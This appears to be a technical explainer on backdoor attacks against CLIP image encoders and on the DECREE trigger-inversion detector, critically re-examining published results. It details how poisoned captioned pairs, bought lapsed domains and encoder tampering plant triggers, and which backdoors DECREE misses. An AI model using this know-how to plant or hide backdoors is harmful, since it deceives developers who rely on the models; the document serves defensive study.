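# Detecting backdoored CLIP models and detecting poisoned training data: DECREE, Adversarial Backdoor Defense and why their results cannot be directly compared

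## How CLIP can be backdoored, and four questions a defender can ask

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular mark, called the trigger. The model works as it should on all other inputs, so ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal the backdoor. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave an early example, a classifier of US street signs that recognised stop signs correctly unless they had a special sticker on them, in which case it classified them as speed-limit signs.

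CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021, is an attractive target for backdoor attacks. It learns from hundreds of millions of web images that no person has checked, and other developers build its image encoder into their own systems, which can then inherit a backdoor.

### How CLIP learns and classifies

CLIP consists of two neural networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. These vectors are called embeddings. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet and trained the two encoders together on a matching task. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs, which gives N × N possible combinations of one image with one caption, only N of them correct.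 Training adjusts the encoders so that the correct pairs get similar embeddings and the N² − N wrong combinations get dissimilar ones. Each batch contained 32,768 pairs, so the encoders had to distinguish every image from tens of thousands of others by its caption alone.

For embeddings scaled to length one, the contrastive loss that training tries to lower is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\langle I_j,T_j\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau}}+\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\langle I_k,T_k\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau}}\right)$$

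Here I_j is the embedding of the j-th image, T_k is the embedding of the k-th caption, and the angle brackets denote their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The learned temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption for an image, out of all captions in the batch. The second is the probability that it assigns to the right image for a caption, out of all images in the batch. The loss is small when both are close to 1.

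This formula has no term for what a picture shows. The pairing of images with captions is the only supervision, so anyone who can choose a few pairs can determine part of what the model learns.

After training, CLIP can sort images into classes for which it has had no labelled examples. This is called zero-shot classification. The user writes one caption per class ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat"), computes the embedding of each, and assigns an image to the class whose caption embedding is most similar to the image's embedding. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 object classes, the best model of Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images. The other common use is the linear probe, in which the user discards the text encoder and trains a small classifier on the image encoder's embeddings.

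### A patch that means banana

Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) describe an attack in *CleanCLIP* that serves well as a running example. They picked 1,500 random images from CC3M (Conceptual Captions 3M, a public set of about three million captioned web images). They pasted a 16 × 16 pixel patch of random noise onto each one and replaced its caption with one such as "a photo of a banana". Then they trained a CLIP model from scratch on the whole dataset. The altered images share only the patch, and their captions all name the same fruit. The easiest way to lower the loss on these pairs is to give every image with the patch an embedding close to that of the banana caption.

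The resulting model labelled 99.94% of patched ImageNet test images as bananas. This is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the attacker's target. Bansal and colleagues exclude images that actually show the target. The model's accuracy on images without the patch, the clean accuracy (CA), was 19.06%. That is poor compared with OpenAI's models but normal for a CLIP trained on only three million pairs. Most experiments on poisoned pretraining use models of about this size because training larger ones many times costs too much.

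The damage is visible in the embeddings too. Bansal and colleagues compared 500 images with triggered copies of themselves, this time with faint noise over the whole picture as the trigger. In a clean model an image and its copy had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, which is what one would hope for, since they show the same object. In the poisoned model the similarity was about 0.2, and the triggered copies had gathered in a cluster of their own. (The paper gives distances of 0.4 and 1.62, from which these similarities follow.)

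The attacker has to stop training from moving the *caption's* embedding towards the patched images, which would lower the loss just as well as moving the images' embeddings but leave the image encoder unharmed. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) does this by using many different captions, found by searching the training data for the target word. Training can then either shift dozens of caption embeddings or learn to associate the patch with the target, and the second is simpler.

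### How little poison it takes, and what it costs

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that an attacker has altered. Carlini and Terzis were the first to poison CLIP-style training. They altered 300 of the three million pairs in CC3M, a rate of 0.01%, and reached an ASR of about 50% in zero-shot classification. Their backdoored models were not measurably less accurate than clean ones. Earlier attacks on ordinary supervised classifiers that left the labels unchanged needed a rate of around 1%.

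Later papers sometimes overstate this result. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, describe success at 0.01% as almost perfect, which the original zero-shot figure does not support. Bansal and colleagues did come close, with an ASR of 98.1% from 300 poisoned pairs and 95.26% from 75. They placed the patch at random on each image, yet Carlini and Terzis found that 75 images poisoned this way had almost no effect on the model. The two teams trained for different lengths of time and used different batch sizes and patch designs, but neither paper isolates the cause of the difference. A few hundred poisoned pairs among three million can be enough, but the ASR depends on the training recipe as well as the poisoning rate.

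The absolute number of poisoned pairs may also matter more than their share of the dataset. When Carlini and Terzis used 300 poisoned pairs, the attack worked about equally well on datasets from 50,000 to three million pairs. With 75 poisoned pairs, it weakened once the dataset passed a million pairs. Larger models were easier to backdoor.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an outsider could cheaply get altered images into a real dataset. Large image-text datasets usually consist of a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures afresh. If a domain's owner stops paying for it, someone else can buy it and put any picture at the listed address. Everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards will get that picture. From the prices of such domains, the researchers calculated that $60 would have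 bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two public datasets of roughly 400 and 700 million pairs. Huang and colleagues cite the same work for a price of $10, but the figure in the paper is $60.

For LAION-400M that comes to about 40,000 images, far more than the 300 that worked on CC3M, but the price and the backdoor result come from separate experiments. Someone who buys a domain controls the pictures but not the captions, which stay fixed in the list, so an attacker targeting bananas would have to find lapsed domains whose captions already mention them. Carlini and colleagues tested an attack under this restriction by altering 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, and it succeeded 60% of the time. However, this was targeted poisoning, which aims to have one chosen picture misclassified, rather than a backdoor with a trigger that works on any picture. I would be surprised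 if the restriction protected anyone, since the captions in the original backdoor attack also came from the dataset, but it is an inference that buying domains would lead to a working backdoor.

They also looked for signs that someone had already done this, and found no malicious case in CC3M or LAION-400M. Six of the ten datasets they studied have since adopted integrity checks on the downloaded files.

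### Poisoned data and tampered models

A defender can end up with a backdoored model by training on web data that an attacker has poisoned, or by downloading a finished model that someone else has tampered with. The review *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026) lists the same two routes, which it calls pretraining data and model updates.

A defender who trains the model has every image and caption and controls the training run. Huang and colleagues assume a defender in this position who does not know the poisoning rate, the trigger, the target or which pairs are poisoned. Such a defender can delete suspicious pairs and retrain the model.

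Someone who downloads a model has only its weights, and perhaps some clean images from elsewhere. Measuring the model's accuracy may not reveal a backdoor, because Gu and colleagues designed their attack to pass that check. Their attacker may change the training data or procedure, or even set the weights by hand, as long as the model scores well on the user's own test images. Bansal and colleagues took a public OpenAI CLIP model with a zero-shot accuracy of 59.6% and trained it further on 500,000 pairs, of which 1,500 carried the banana patch. The ASR rose from 0% to 94.6%, while clean accuracy fell to 58.4%, a drop few users would notice.

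How an attacker plants a backdoor does not determine whether the defender has the model, the training data or both. Suppose an honest laboratory trains a model on poisoned web data and publishes only the weights. The attacker tampered only with the data, but people who download the model have no data to inspect. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) assumes roughly this situation, with an attacker who slips samples into an encoder's training set and a defender who has little or no access to that set.

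### Attacks that recur in the literature

Tests of defences draw on a small stock of attacks:

- BadNets pastes a small visible patch onto the image, as in the banana example.
- Blended mixes a pattern faintly into the whole image. It comes from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*.
- WaNet bends the image slightly and smoothly. *WaNet* (2021) introduced it as a trigger that people hardly notice.
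- BadEncoder tampers with a pretrained encoder so that triggered images get nearly the same embedding as an example of the attacker's choosing.
- BadCLIP is a line of attacks designed for CLIP, with triggers optimised to escape detection and to survive further training.

The latest paper in the BadCLIP line, *BadCLIP++* (2026), claims near-perfect ASR with 0.3% of pairs poisoned, in experiments that covered nineteen defences. That rate is still small, but it is thirty times the 0.01% in Carlini and Terzis.

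*Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) classifies BadNets as a visible trigger and WaNet as an invisible one. Which kind is harder to defend against depends on the defence. When Bansal and colleagues tried to remove backdoors by further training on 10,000 clean pairs, WaNet's ASR fell to 0.16%, but BadNets' fell only to 53%. They also tested a label-consistent attack, which adds the patch only to images whose captions already mention bananas and leaves the captions unchanged. The ASR was still 83.58%, even though each poisoned image appears to match its caption.

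### Four questions

A defender can ask four different things, and much confusion in this field comes from treating the answers as interchangeable.

| Question | Family | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is this model backdoored? | Model-level detection | One verdict per model |
| Is this training pair poisoned? | Data-level detection | A score or verdict per pair |
| Is this incoming image triggered? | Input-level detection | A verdict per image sent to a deployed model |
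| How can someone make this model safe? | Model repair | A changed model, with no verdict required |

Each family is defined by what its methods test or, in the case of repair, what they change. The materials a method uses are a poor guide to its family. DECREE, the method of Feng and colleagues, tests whether an encoder is backdoored by searching for a small trigger, but it needs a set of images to run the search. Local outlier detection, which Huang and colleagues applied to CC3M, looks for poisoned training pairs, but it uses the embeddings that a CLIP model gives them.

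Bansal and colleagues tested a data-level method that depends even more plainly on a model. They ran every pair in the poisoned CC3M through a public CLIP model that they took to be clean, and flagged the pairs whose image and caption matched worst. A clean model has not learned to associate the patch with bananas, so it should give a low score to a patched picture of a dog with a banana caption. This caught 64.66% of the 1,500 BadNets pairs and 54.26% of the Blended ones, but only three of the 1,500 label-consistent pairs, because their captions were true. The method relies entirely on the CLIP model's scores to identify poisoned data, but it doesn't test whether that model is clean.

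A defender can repair a model without first detecting a backdoor. CleanCLIP, proposed by Bansal and colleagues, trains a suspect model further on clean pairs, with an added objective that compares each image and each caption with an altered copy of itself. With 100,000 clean pairs, it cut the ASR of the BadNets model from 99.94% to 10.46% and lowered clean accuracy by about one percentage point. Adversarial Backdoor Defense also repairs a CLIP model on the assumption that it is poisoned. A user who ran either method on a clean model would not learn that it had been clean.

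For this reason, the families report different numbers. Studies of repair give ASR and CA before and after the repair. Studies of detection often give the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The cases may be models, training pairs or incoming images, and an AUC is hard to interpret without knowing which.

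## DECREE: searching an encoder for a small trigger

A defender who has a finished model but not its training data does not know what a trigger would look like. There are too many possible patches to try one by one, but an optimisation procedure can search for a small pattern that acts as a trigger. DECREE, by Feng and colleagues, applies this technique, called trigger inversion, to image encoders such as CLIP's. Earlier work used trigger inversion on classifiers, but those methods do not carry over to encoders, and DECREE is designed to address the reasons why.

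### Neural Cleanse and its need for labels

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) applied trigger inversion to ordinary classifiers, which give each image one label from a fixed list. For example, a traffic-sign classifier might have a backdoor that makes it label any sign with a white square on it as a speed-limit sign. Adding the square is enough to make the classifier label every image a speed-limit sign, but making it label every image a yield sign requires changing a large part of each image, because the change must outweigh what the image really shows. A label that takes an unusually small change to reach is therefore probably the target of a backdoor.

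The method goes through the labels one at a time. For a label y it searches for a pattern Δ, which is an image of the same size as the input, and a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Stamping them on an image x gives

$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}$$

where i and j are the pixel's position and c is its colour channel. A mask value of 1 replaces the pixel with the pattern, and a value of 0 leaves it alone. Over a set of clean images, the search minimises

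$$\ell\big(y, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The first term measures how far the classifier f is from giving the stamped images the label y. The second term uses the L1 norm of the mask, which is the sum of its values and roughly the number of pixels the trigger covers. The weight λ balances the two terms, and Wang and colleagues adjusted it during the search so that more than 99% of the images still got the label.

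This gives one trigger size per label. A label's anomaly index is the distance between its trigger size and the median, divided by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation, a robust measure of how much the sizes vary. Neural Cleanse marks a label as a backdoor target if its trigger is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. In the original tests, all six backdoored models had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts had an index below 2.

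The search may find a different pattern from the attacker's. On a face-recognition model with a 24 × 24 pixel trigger (576 pixels), the search found one with a norm of only 171. For a different attack, with a trigger of about 3,500 pixels, it found one with a norm of 311 in another part of the image. These differences do not harm detection, which only requires finding some small pattern that works as a trigger.

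Neural Cleanse needs a target label for its search, and its anomaly index compares each label with all the others. An image encoder has no labels because it outputs only a vector.

### Scanning a classifier built on the encoder

One way around the problem is to train a classifier on the encoder's embeddings and scan the classifier instead. Feng and colleagues tried this with a backdoored encoder trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The attack target was a picture of the digit one from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They built three classifiers on this encoder.

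The SVHN classifier, whose classes include the digit one, had an anomaly index of 2.18, just above the threshold of 2. The index was 1.23 for a classifier of everyday objects (STL-10) and 1.49 for one of German traffic signs (GTSRB), so Neural Cleanse classified both as clean. ABS, another scanner for classifiers, produced the same three results. All three classifiers used the same encoder, so detection depended on whether the defender happened to choose a task that included the attacker's target. The defender has no way to know which of an encoder's many possible tasks to choose.

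Choosing a classification task that contains the attacker's target may not be enough either. In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) ran Neural Cleanse on classifiers that had inherited a working backdoor from the encoder, and it did not detect them. In a later timing test by Feng and colleagues, it missed one backdoored encoder even though the classifier's task contained the target. Neural Cleanse cannot be used this way with zero-shot classification, which has no trained classifier to scan.

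A detector could also learn from examples. MNTD trains a second model to tell clean models from backdoored ones, and it needs 2,048 of each. According to Feng and colleagues, making one backdoored encoder by contrastive learning takes 48 hours, so training 2,048 of them one after another would take about eleven years. Jia and colleagues did adapt MNTD to encoders, but they found its accuracy low.

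### Triggered images gather in one place

DECREE uses the similarity between embeddings in place of the missing label. Feng and colleagues measured the mean cosine similarity among the embeddings of 1,024 random CIFAR-10 images. In a clean encoder, stamping a trigger on all the images raised it slightly, from 0.2193 to 0.2922. In a backdoored encoder, the trigger raised it from 0.2442 to 0.9904, so the typical angle between two embeddings fell from about 76 degrees to about 8.

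Bansal and colleagues compared images with their own triggered copies, whereas DECREE compares different triggered images with each other. The backdoored encoder gives these images nearly identical embeddings, whatever they show. Without the trigger, the average similarity between images is almost the same in the clean and backdoored encoders, so a defender who looks only at ordinary images has little evidence of a backdoor.

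The embeddings of triggered images crowd together because the attacker wants each one to be close to the embedding of the attack target. If each lies within 4 degrees of the target, any two lie within 8 degrees of each other, so their cosine similarity is at least 0.99. The defender can therefore look for this crowded region, which Feng and colleagues call a dense area, without knowing where the target is.

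The sign of a backdoor is how little of the image a pattern has to cover to make all the embeddings similar. Similarity alone proves nothing, because completely covering every image with the same picture would produce it in any encoder. In a backdoored encoder, a small patch should be enough to move every image's embedding into the dense area. A clean encoder has no such area, so the pattern has to hide much more of each image.

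### The search, step by step

DECREE starts with the encoder E, a set of clean images (the shadow dataset) and a randomly chosen mask and pattern. Feng and colleagues used 1,000 clean images in their main experiments. As in Neural Cleanse, the mask m has one value per pixel and the pattern t has the size of a full image, but the mask has the opposite meaning:

$$x'_{i,j,c} = m_{i,j}\,x_{i,j,c} + (1-m_{i,j})\,t_{i,j,c}$$

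A value of 1 now keeps the original pixel, and 0 replaces it.

DECREE stamps the same trigger on a batch of N images, computes their embeddings, and averages the similarity over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\cos\big(E(x'_p),\,E(x'_q)\big)$$

The minus sign is there because optimisers minimise by convention. When all the embeddings point the same way, the value is −1. The sum also includes each image paired with itself, which always gives a similarity of 1, but in a batch of 128 these are less than 1% of all pairs.

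DECREE then looks for the smallest trigger that makes the images similar enough:

$$\min_{m,\,t}\ \lVert 1-m\rVert_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal{L} < \beta,\qquad \beta=-0.99$$

The mean similarity must therefore exceed 0.99. The pattern replaces a fraction 1 − m of each pixel, and the sum of these fractions is the size of the trigger.

Feng and colleagues print a different objective, which minimises the norm of m itself, in both the preprint and the published conference version. If m marks the pixels to keep, this objective would favour the largest possible trigger. A mask of zeros replaces every image with the same pattern, so all the embeddings coincide, the constraint holds, and the norm of m is zero. This would be the solution for every encoder, clean or backdoored. The reported results show small triggers for backdoored encoders and large ones for clean encoders, so the error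 must be in the notation. It may come from reversing Neural Cleanse's mask convention in one equation but not the other, since minimising the norm of m is correct under the original convention.

A reimplementation by Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, writes the trigger explicitly as a = 1 − m. It also shows how to run the search in practice. Standard optimisers do not handle a strict constraint well, so Jin and colleagues turned it into a penalty and minimised

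$$\mathrm{PL}^1 + 10\cdot\max(0,\ \mathcal{L}-\beta) + 0.001\cdot \mathrm{TV}(m)$$

The first term is the trigger's size as a share of the image. The second is zero when the mean similarity is above 0.99 and grows as the similarity falls below that. The last term, total variation, measures how much neighbouring mask values differ, which discourages scattered specks. The search runs for 400 steps.

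In each step, the procedure computes how a small change to each value of the mask and pattern would affect the objective, then moves each value in the direction that lowers it. The search adjusts only this one small trigger and keeps the encoder's weights fixed. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025), which ran DECREE on CLIP models as part of a study of backdoor removal, gives this as the reason the method needs little compute.

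### From a trigger to a verdict

Large images have more pixels to cover than small ones, so Feng and colleagues divide the size of the inverted trigger by the largest L1 norm that an input to the encoder can have. They call the result the proportionate L1 norm, or PL1-norm. For a colour image of height H and width W with pixel values between 0 and 1,

$$\mathrm{PL}^1 = \frac{\lVert 1-\tilde m\rVert_1}{3HW}$$

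where m̃ is the mask at the end of the search. DECREE declares the encoder backdoored if this is below a threshold τ, which they set at 0.1.

In one DECREE experiment, the attack used a white 10 × 10 pixel square in the lower right corner of 32 × 32 pixel images. The inverted triggers had a mean L1 norm of 113.99 over five encoders. The largest possible input norm is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072, so the score is 113.99 / 3,072 = 0.037. DECREE flags such an encoder because the score is well below 0.1.

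The real square covers 100 of the 1,024 pixels, or 9.8% of the image, which is far more than 3.7%. Feng and colleagues explain the gap by saying that an encoder learns only part of the trigger. Their definitions suggest a simpler reason. The mask has one value per pixel, while the denominator counts three colour channels per pixel. If the norm is the sum of the mask values as defined, even a trigger that replaces the whole image has a score of only one third. The results for squares of different sizes fit this reading well:

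| Real trigger | Pixels covered | L1 norm of inverted trigger | PL1-norm | L1 norm / 1,024 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 25 | 36.44 | 0.012 | 3.6% |
| 7 × 7 | 49 | 44.38 | 0.014 | 4.3% |
| 10 × 10 | 100 | 113.99 | 0.037 | 11.1% |
| 12 × 12 | 144 | 135.19 | 0.044 | 13.2% |
| 14 × 14 | 196 | 150.76 | 0.049 | 14.7% |

The first four columns come from Feng and colleagues, and the last is calculated by division. The inverted triggers are roughly the same size as the real ones, except for the largest, so the missing factor of three accounts for most of the gap. A threshold of 0.1 would then correspond to about 30% of the image's area, not 10%.

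This does not undermine their detection results, because dividing every score by the same number leaves the order of the encoders unchanged. It does matter when others reuse the threshold. Jin and colleagues also set the PL1-norm threshold at 0.10 but divide by H × W, without the factor of three, which makes it quite a different test. On their scale, the worked example would score 0.111, above the threshold, and the encoder would pass as clean.

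### The test on 444 encoders

Feng and colleagues ran DECREE on 111 clean and 333 backdoored encoders, using the same threshold for all. The triggers were white squares in the lower right corner, 10 × 10 pixels on small images and 24 × 24 on images of 224 × 224 pixels. The three attack targets were a "priority" traffic sign from GTSRB, the digit one from SVHN and a truck from STL-10. The target was a picture in some attacks and a set of captions containing the target word in others.

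| Encoders | Clean | False alarms | Backdoored | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, target is a picture | 75 | 2 | 225 | 225 |
| ImageNet, target is a picture | 12 | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| CLIP, target is a picture | 12 | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| CLIP, target is a set of captions | 12 | 0 | 36 | 33 |
| Total | 111 | 2 | 333 | 330 |

DECREE detected 99.1% of the backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged 1.8% of the clean ones. Its AUC was 0.998 over all 444 encoders, with each encoder counted as one case.

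All three misses were CLIP encoders whose target was a set of captions with the word "one". Feng and colleagues attribute the misses to the attack's 18 caption templates, such as "a photo of a" and "a blurry photo of a", which they say gave the triggered images several points to gather around. That is plausible, but the attacks with "priority" and "truck" used the same templates, and DECREE caught all 24 of those encoders. For CLIP encoders alone the AUC was 1.000, so the misses still scored lower than every clean encoder. A slightly higher threshold would have separated the backdoored encoders from the clean ones, but a defender with a single suspect encoder has no such group on which to adjust the threshold.

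The test also makes DECREE look more reliable because it included three backdoored encoders for every clean one. Backdoors are presumably rare among the models that people download. If one encoder in a thousand had a backdoor and the error rates stayed the same, about 95% of DECREE's alarms would be false. An alarm would still be a good reason to look more closely or use another model.

Feng and colleagues also left out encoders with weak backdoors. They included attacks with a picture as target only if the ASR in a downstream classifier was at least 99%, and attacks with captions only if the z-score was above 2.5. The z-score, which Carlini and Terzis introduced, measures how much more similar the encoder's embeddings of images become once the images carry the trigger. DECREE searches for the same effect, so the selection favoured encoders that it was likely to catch. This is a reasonable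 way to exclude failed attacks, but it means the 99.1% cannot be extended to weak backdoors.

DECREE is much faster than Neural Cleanse and ABS. On encoders trained on CIFAR-10, a scan took 15 to 20 seconds with DECREE, roughly 5 to 10 minutes with Neural Cleanse and 3 to 6 minutes with ABS. The other two methods also needed a classifier, which took more than an hour to train. DECREE is faster because it searches for one trigger per encoder, while Neural Cleanse searches for one per label. Wang and colleagues needed 5.2 hours for a full Neural Cleanse scan of a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels. DECREE's times come from small encoders, and CLIP's images have 49 times as many pixels as CIFAR-10's.

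### How the CLIP encoders were made

Only 24 of the clean encoders and 72 of the backdoored ones were CLIP encoders, and all 96 were ResNet-50s, a type of convolutional network. Two thirds of the encoders tested were CIFAR-10 encoders, so the overall figures mostly reflect results on small networks that process tiny images.

CLIP's training data is not public, so Feng and colleagues downloaded a pretrained CLIP encoder and trained it further on ImageNet with SimCLR, a contrastive method that uses images without captions. The twelve clean CLIP encoders are presumably variants of this one model, which makes them much weaker evidence about false alarms than twelve models trained by different teams on different data would be.

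For the attacks with a picture as target, they used the code that Jia and colleagues had published for BadEncoder. The attacker starts from a clean pretrained encoder and needs some unlabelled images and at least one picture of the target, then adjusts the encoder's weights to achieve three things:

- An ordinary image keeps nearly the same embedding as in the clean encoder, so accuracy does not suffer.
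- The target picture also keeps nearly the same embedding, so classifiers still recognise it.
- An image with the trigger gets nearly the same embedding as the target picture.

Achieving the third aim directly creates the dense area. Jia and colleagues applied the attack to OpenAI's CLIP encoder and reported high attack success rates while downstream classifiers kept their accuracy.

For the attacks with captions, Feng and colleagues had to reproduce the method of Carlini and Terzis, who had not released their code. Feng's team fine-tuned the image encoder on triggered images paired with target captions, whereas Carlini and Terzis had mixed poisoned pairs into a full training set.

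So none of the 72 backdoored CLIP encoders came from pretraining on poisoned web data, although the paper's threat model assumes a poisoned training set. The results are good evidence about encoders tampered with after training. Whether they hold for encoders that acquired a backdoor during pretraining depends on whether pretraining on poisoned data also produces such similar embeddings for triggered images, which remains unknown from this test.

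### Vision transformers and a smaller patch

*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* adds some evidence on both points. Its CLIP models were vision transformers, a design that cuts the image into squares and processes them as a sequence. The backdoors came from further training of the whole model on 500,000 pairs from CC3M, 1,500 of them poisoned, with "banana" as the target. This is still not pretraining from scratch, but the poison arrived mixed with a large amount of clean data. The resulting scores, as percentages, were:

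| Model | ViT-B/32 (smaller) | ViT-L/14 (larger) |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 14.74% | 30.08% |
| BadNets patch | 2.12% | 1.94% |
| Blended | 4.45% | 3.55% |
| WaNet | 9.23% | 4.39% |

A threshold of 10% correctly classifies all six backdoored models and both clean ones. The study describes the triggers of the backdoored models as an order of magnitude smaller than those of the clean model. That is a fair description for the patch, where the ratio is about 7 for the smaller model and 15 for the larger. For WaNet on the smaller model, the ratio is only 1.6, and the score is less than one percentage point below the threshold.

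The two clean models' scores also differ by a factor of two. A clean encoder of another design might well score below 10%, and one clean model of each size is not enough to show how much scores vary. The study compared each suspect encoder with a clean one of the same architecture instead of using a fixed threshold. This is safer, but it requires a trusted model, and someone who has one can often use it instead of the suspect.

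The real BadNets patch in these experiments measured 16 × 16 pixels, or 256 pixels, but the inverted trigger for the smaller model had a norm of 3,187. That is four times the size of the patch, even with each colour channel counted separately. In Neural Cleanse, inverted triggers tended to be smaller than the real ones. The difference may arise because DECREE requires a mean similarity of 0.99. The attack works in zero-shot classification as long as the banana caption is the closest one, so the triggered images can be some way apart from each other. The search must then add more pixels to bring them together. The PL1-norm is useful for comparing encoders, but it is a poor estimate of the size of the attacker's trigger.

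### Other triggers, other images and fewer images

The patch's colour and texture also affect the score. On CIFAR-10 encoders, Feng and colleagues got a mean score of 0.037 for a white square, 0.081 for a purple one, 0.082 for a green one and 0.016 for squares with a random texture. Moving the white square to the centre or the upper left corner made little difference. All of these means are below the threshold of 0.1, but changing the colour from white to green closed more than two thirds of the gap. Each mean covers five encoders, so some individual encoders may have scored closer to the threshold.

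Someone who downloads an encoder often has none of its training images. To test this case, Feng and colleagues scanned encoders trained on CIFAR-10 using STL-10 images as the shadow dataset. The scores still clearly separated clean encoders from backdoored ones and were similar to those in the original experiments. The CLIP tests also used other images, since nobody outside OpenAI has CLIP's training images.

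It makes sense that the source of the images matters little. An attacker needs the trigger to work on pictures the encoder has never encountered, so it should also work on the defender's pictures. However, STL-10 and CIFAR-10 both contain photographs of everyday objects, so switching between them was a fairly small change. If a defender had only medical scans or satellite pictures, a clean encoder might already produce similar embeddings for such images. The search would then need a smaller pattern to reach 0.99, which could cause a false alarm.

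The number of images seems to matter even less. For a backdoored encoder, the score was 0.037 with 1,000 images, 0.035 with 100 and 0.034 with 50. Feng and colleagues conclude that the method is insensitive to the size of the shadow dataset. Backdoored encoders do remain detectable with 50 images, but clean encoders were not included in this comparison. With fewer images to bring together, the search can find a smaller trigger, as the slight fall in the scores suggests. If the same happens with clean encoders, a very small shadow dataset would increase the risk of false alarms.

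### What DECREE assumes

DECREE does not need to know the attack target, the labels of any images or the task for which someone will use the encoder. It does make several other assumptions:

- The defender has the encoder's weights and can compute gradients through it. An online service that only returns embeddings is not enough.
- The defender has some clean images, though they need not come from the training data.
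- The backdoor is in the image encoder. DECREE does not search for triggers made of words.
- The trigger is a fixed, patch-like mark, the same on every image.
- The trigger works on images of all classes other than the target.
- The attack nearly always succeeds. Feng and colleagues expect an ASR above 99%.

Anyone who downloads an open model can easily meet the first two. The others concern the attacker, and the defender cannot check them in advance. A low score is evidence of a backdoor even if they don't hold, because the search has found a small pattern that makes unrelated images look alike to the encoder. A high score may mean that the encoder is clean, or that the attacker used a kind of backdoor that the search is not suited to, and DECREE does miss some attacks of that kind.

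## Backdoors that DECREE misses

DECREE is designed to detect backdoors with a fixed, patch-like trigger that works on images of every class and almost always succeeds. Feng and colleagues also ran it on three published attacks outside their main test, two of which each break one of these assumptions. SSLBackdoor produced a weak backdoor, with an ASR below 10%, and CTRL spreads its trigger over the whole image. Both encoders had a PL1-norm of about 0.23, well above the threshold of 0.1, so DECREE classified them as clean. The third attack, CorruptEncoder, has a patch-like trigger and a high ASR. Its encoder scored about 0.08, so DECREE detected the backdoor.

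All three attacks poison the data an encoder learns from. The backdoored CLIP encoders in the main test came from further training of a finished model, so these attacks provide initial evidence about a case that test left out. DECREE detected one of the three, which is far below 99.1%, but Feng and colleagues give only one approximate score per attack, too little to estimate a detection rate.

### Weak backdoors

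Feng and colleagues attribute the SSLBackdoor miss to its low ASR. This makes sense because a trigger that rarely works probably does not draw images into a dense area. How much the miss matters depends on the number of classes in the task. An ASR of 10% is no better than chance with ten classes but a hundred times chance with a thousand.

However, DECREE can detect some backdoors that have a low ASR. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) applied BadEncoder to a large CLIP vision transformer and connected the encoder to LLaVA, a language model that describes images. LLaVA's descriptions mentioned the attack target for only 2.2% of triggered images on average, but DECREE still scored the encoder below 0.1.

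The attack had badly damaged this encoder. Its embeddings of ordinary images had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.55 with the original encoder's. The embeddings of triggered images had probably clustered somewhere other than the target, which is enough for a low DECREE score. DECREE measures how easily a small pattern makes embeddings alike, which is related to the ASR but different from it.

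### Triggers that cover the whole image

In later tests on CLIP vision transformers, DECREE gave low scores to models with Blended and WaNet backdoors, which both alter the entire image. This contradicts the inference from the CTRL result that DECREE cannot find whole-image triggers.

The arithmetic of the search explains why it can find Blended. In the version that *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* tested, a triggered image is 80% original picture and 20% noise:

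$$x' = 0.8\,x + 0.2\,N$$

This has the same form as DECREE's stamp, with a mask value of 0.8 at every pixel. The trigger replaces a fifth of each pixel, so its size is 0.2 × H × W. Dividing by 3 × H × W gives a PL1-norm of 0.067, which is already below the threshold. DECREE adds up how much of each pixel a trigger replaces, so a faint pattern over the whole image can count as small.

The WaNet results are harder to explain, because WaNet moves parts of the image around, which no fixed pattern can reproduce. The search must have found another pattern that also makes the embeddings alike. This may be why WaNet's score on the smaller transformer, 9.23%, was so close to the threshold.

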